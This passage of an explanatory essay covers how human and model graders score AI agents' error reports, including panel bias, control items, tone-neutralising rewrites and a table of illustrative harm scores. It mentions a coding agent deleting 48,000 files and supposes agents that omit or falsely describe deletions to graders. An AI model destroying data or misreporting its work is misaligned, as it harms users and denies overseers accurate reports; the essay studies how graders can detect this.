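A panel of different graders can cancel out individual biases. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how people and 23 language models rated the harm of 1,580 stereotypes. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated almost every kind of stereotype as less harmful than people did, in some cases by about a point. Several OpenAI models gave ratings close to the human ones or slightly harsher. A panel of only Google models would not have revealed this leniency.

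On a typical stereotype, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, so high agreement can make a panel of models look more reliable than it is. A panel can't remove a bias that most of its members share, which is why Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's juries still favoured apologies. Including people with different attitudes to apologies would help, but human ratings are slow and expensive. One compromise is to have people rate a random sample of reports, plus every report on which the models disagree.

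### Control items

A control item is a case with a known answer that a manager mixes in with the ordinary work. If a grader scores a deletion at 4 in January and an equivalent one at 3 in March, the grader has probably become more lenient. The manager can also measure the tone effect by including the same control item twice, once in flat language and once in contrite language.

A single pair provides very little information about an individual grader. With the standard deviation of 1.0 used above, 20 pairs from one grader would give a standard error of 0.22, so only a tone effect of about 0.44 or more would be statistically significant. Control items are therefore better for monitoring a team or an automated grader, which can score hundreds of pairs, than for judging one employee.

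Every control item takes up time that a grader could spend on a real report. Experienced graders may also learn to recognise control items and grade them more carefully, in which case the results would overstate the quality of their ordinary work. Managers can make this less likely by replacing the items regularly and basing them on real incidents.

### Over-correction

Rewriting an output in a neutral tone can remove useful information. *AI Apology* describes an experiment in which Albayram and colleagues (2020) compared a machine that promised to do better after an error with one that said, "I cannot do better than this." The promise raised trust at first, but trust fell sharply when the machine failed again. People found the pessimistic message more believable. A neutral rewriter might delete that message as an emotional remark, and the user would lose the only statement of what to expect.

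Urgent wording can also be useful. The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in September told the developer to stop and read its message. If a rewriter had removed "stop" as too dramatic, the developer would have had less reason to act quickly. A safer procedure is to list every claim, warning and instruction in the original and check that they all appear in the rewrite.

A rule against apologies could also discourage agents from disclosing errors. If graders deduct a point whenever an agent says "I am so sorry", training could teach it to leave out the whole paragraph, including the admission that it deleted something. Scoring disclosure separately reduces this risk. Graders who have just learned about tone effects may become too harsh, as the judges in the speeding case did when they fined the apologetic driver more.

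Developers can detect over-correction by testing a remedy on two kinds of pairs. In matched pairs, only the tone differs, so the difference in scores should shrink toward zero without changing sign. In the other pairs, one version contains extra information that should change the score, so the difference in scores should remain. *Judging the Judges* shows why both tests are necessary. Having graders compare two answers in both orders helped them recognise ties but also threw out correct verdicts when one answer was clearly better.

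### The deleted records, scored

The table shows both tests applied to the report of the 200 deleted records. The numbers are invented average harm scores on a five-point scale, where graders count the outcome of the whole episode. The flat version with instructions is new and is matched with the contrite version that has the same instructions.

| Version | No remedy | Harm rated from the log, then revised for verified facts | Careless neutral rewrite |
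|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Contrite | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Flat, with instructions | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Contrite, with instructions | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

When nothing is done to reduce the tone effect, an apologetic tone lowers the harm score by 0.3 points, whether or not the report includes recovery instructions. Accurate instructions lower the score by 1.2 points, as they should, because the company will probably get its records back.

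Both remedies eliminate the tone effect, but the careless rewrite also removed the instructions, perhaps because they resembled the polite offers of help that end many chatbot messages. Graders then scored a recoverable deletion as if the records were probably gone. A developer who tested only matched pairs would think the remedies worked equally well, but comparing the first and third rows reveals the problem.

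Blame needs a separate comparison. If the contrite version lowered blame from 3.4 to 2.8 without a remedy, having raters judge harm from the log first might not change that. Whether the drop needs correcting depends on whether the developer wants regret to affect blame ratings.

The researchers can't use these reports to test whether graders notice an error, because all of them admit the deletion. They would need a neutral and a warm report that both falsely state that every deleted record was a duplicate, each with the log attached. Suppose that 80 percent of graders catch the false claim in the neutral report and 65 percent catch it in the warm one. Rewriting the warm report in a neutral tone might raise its rate to 80 percent, but a fifth of graders would still miss the error. A program that compares each deleted record with the remaining ones could catch it regardless of how the agent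 describes its work.
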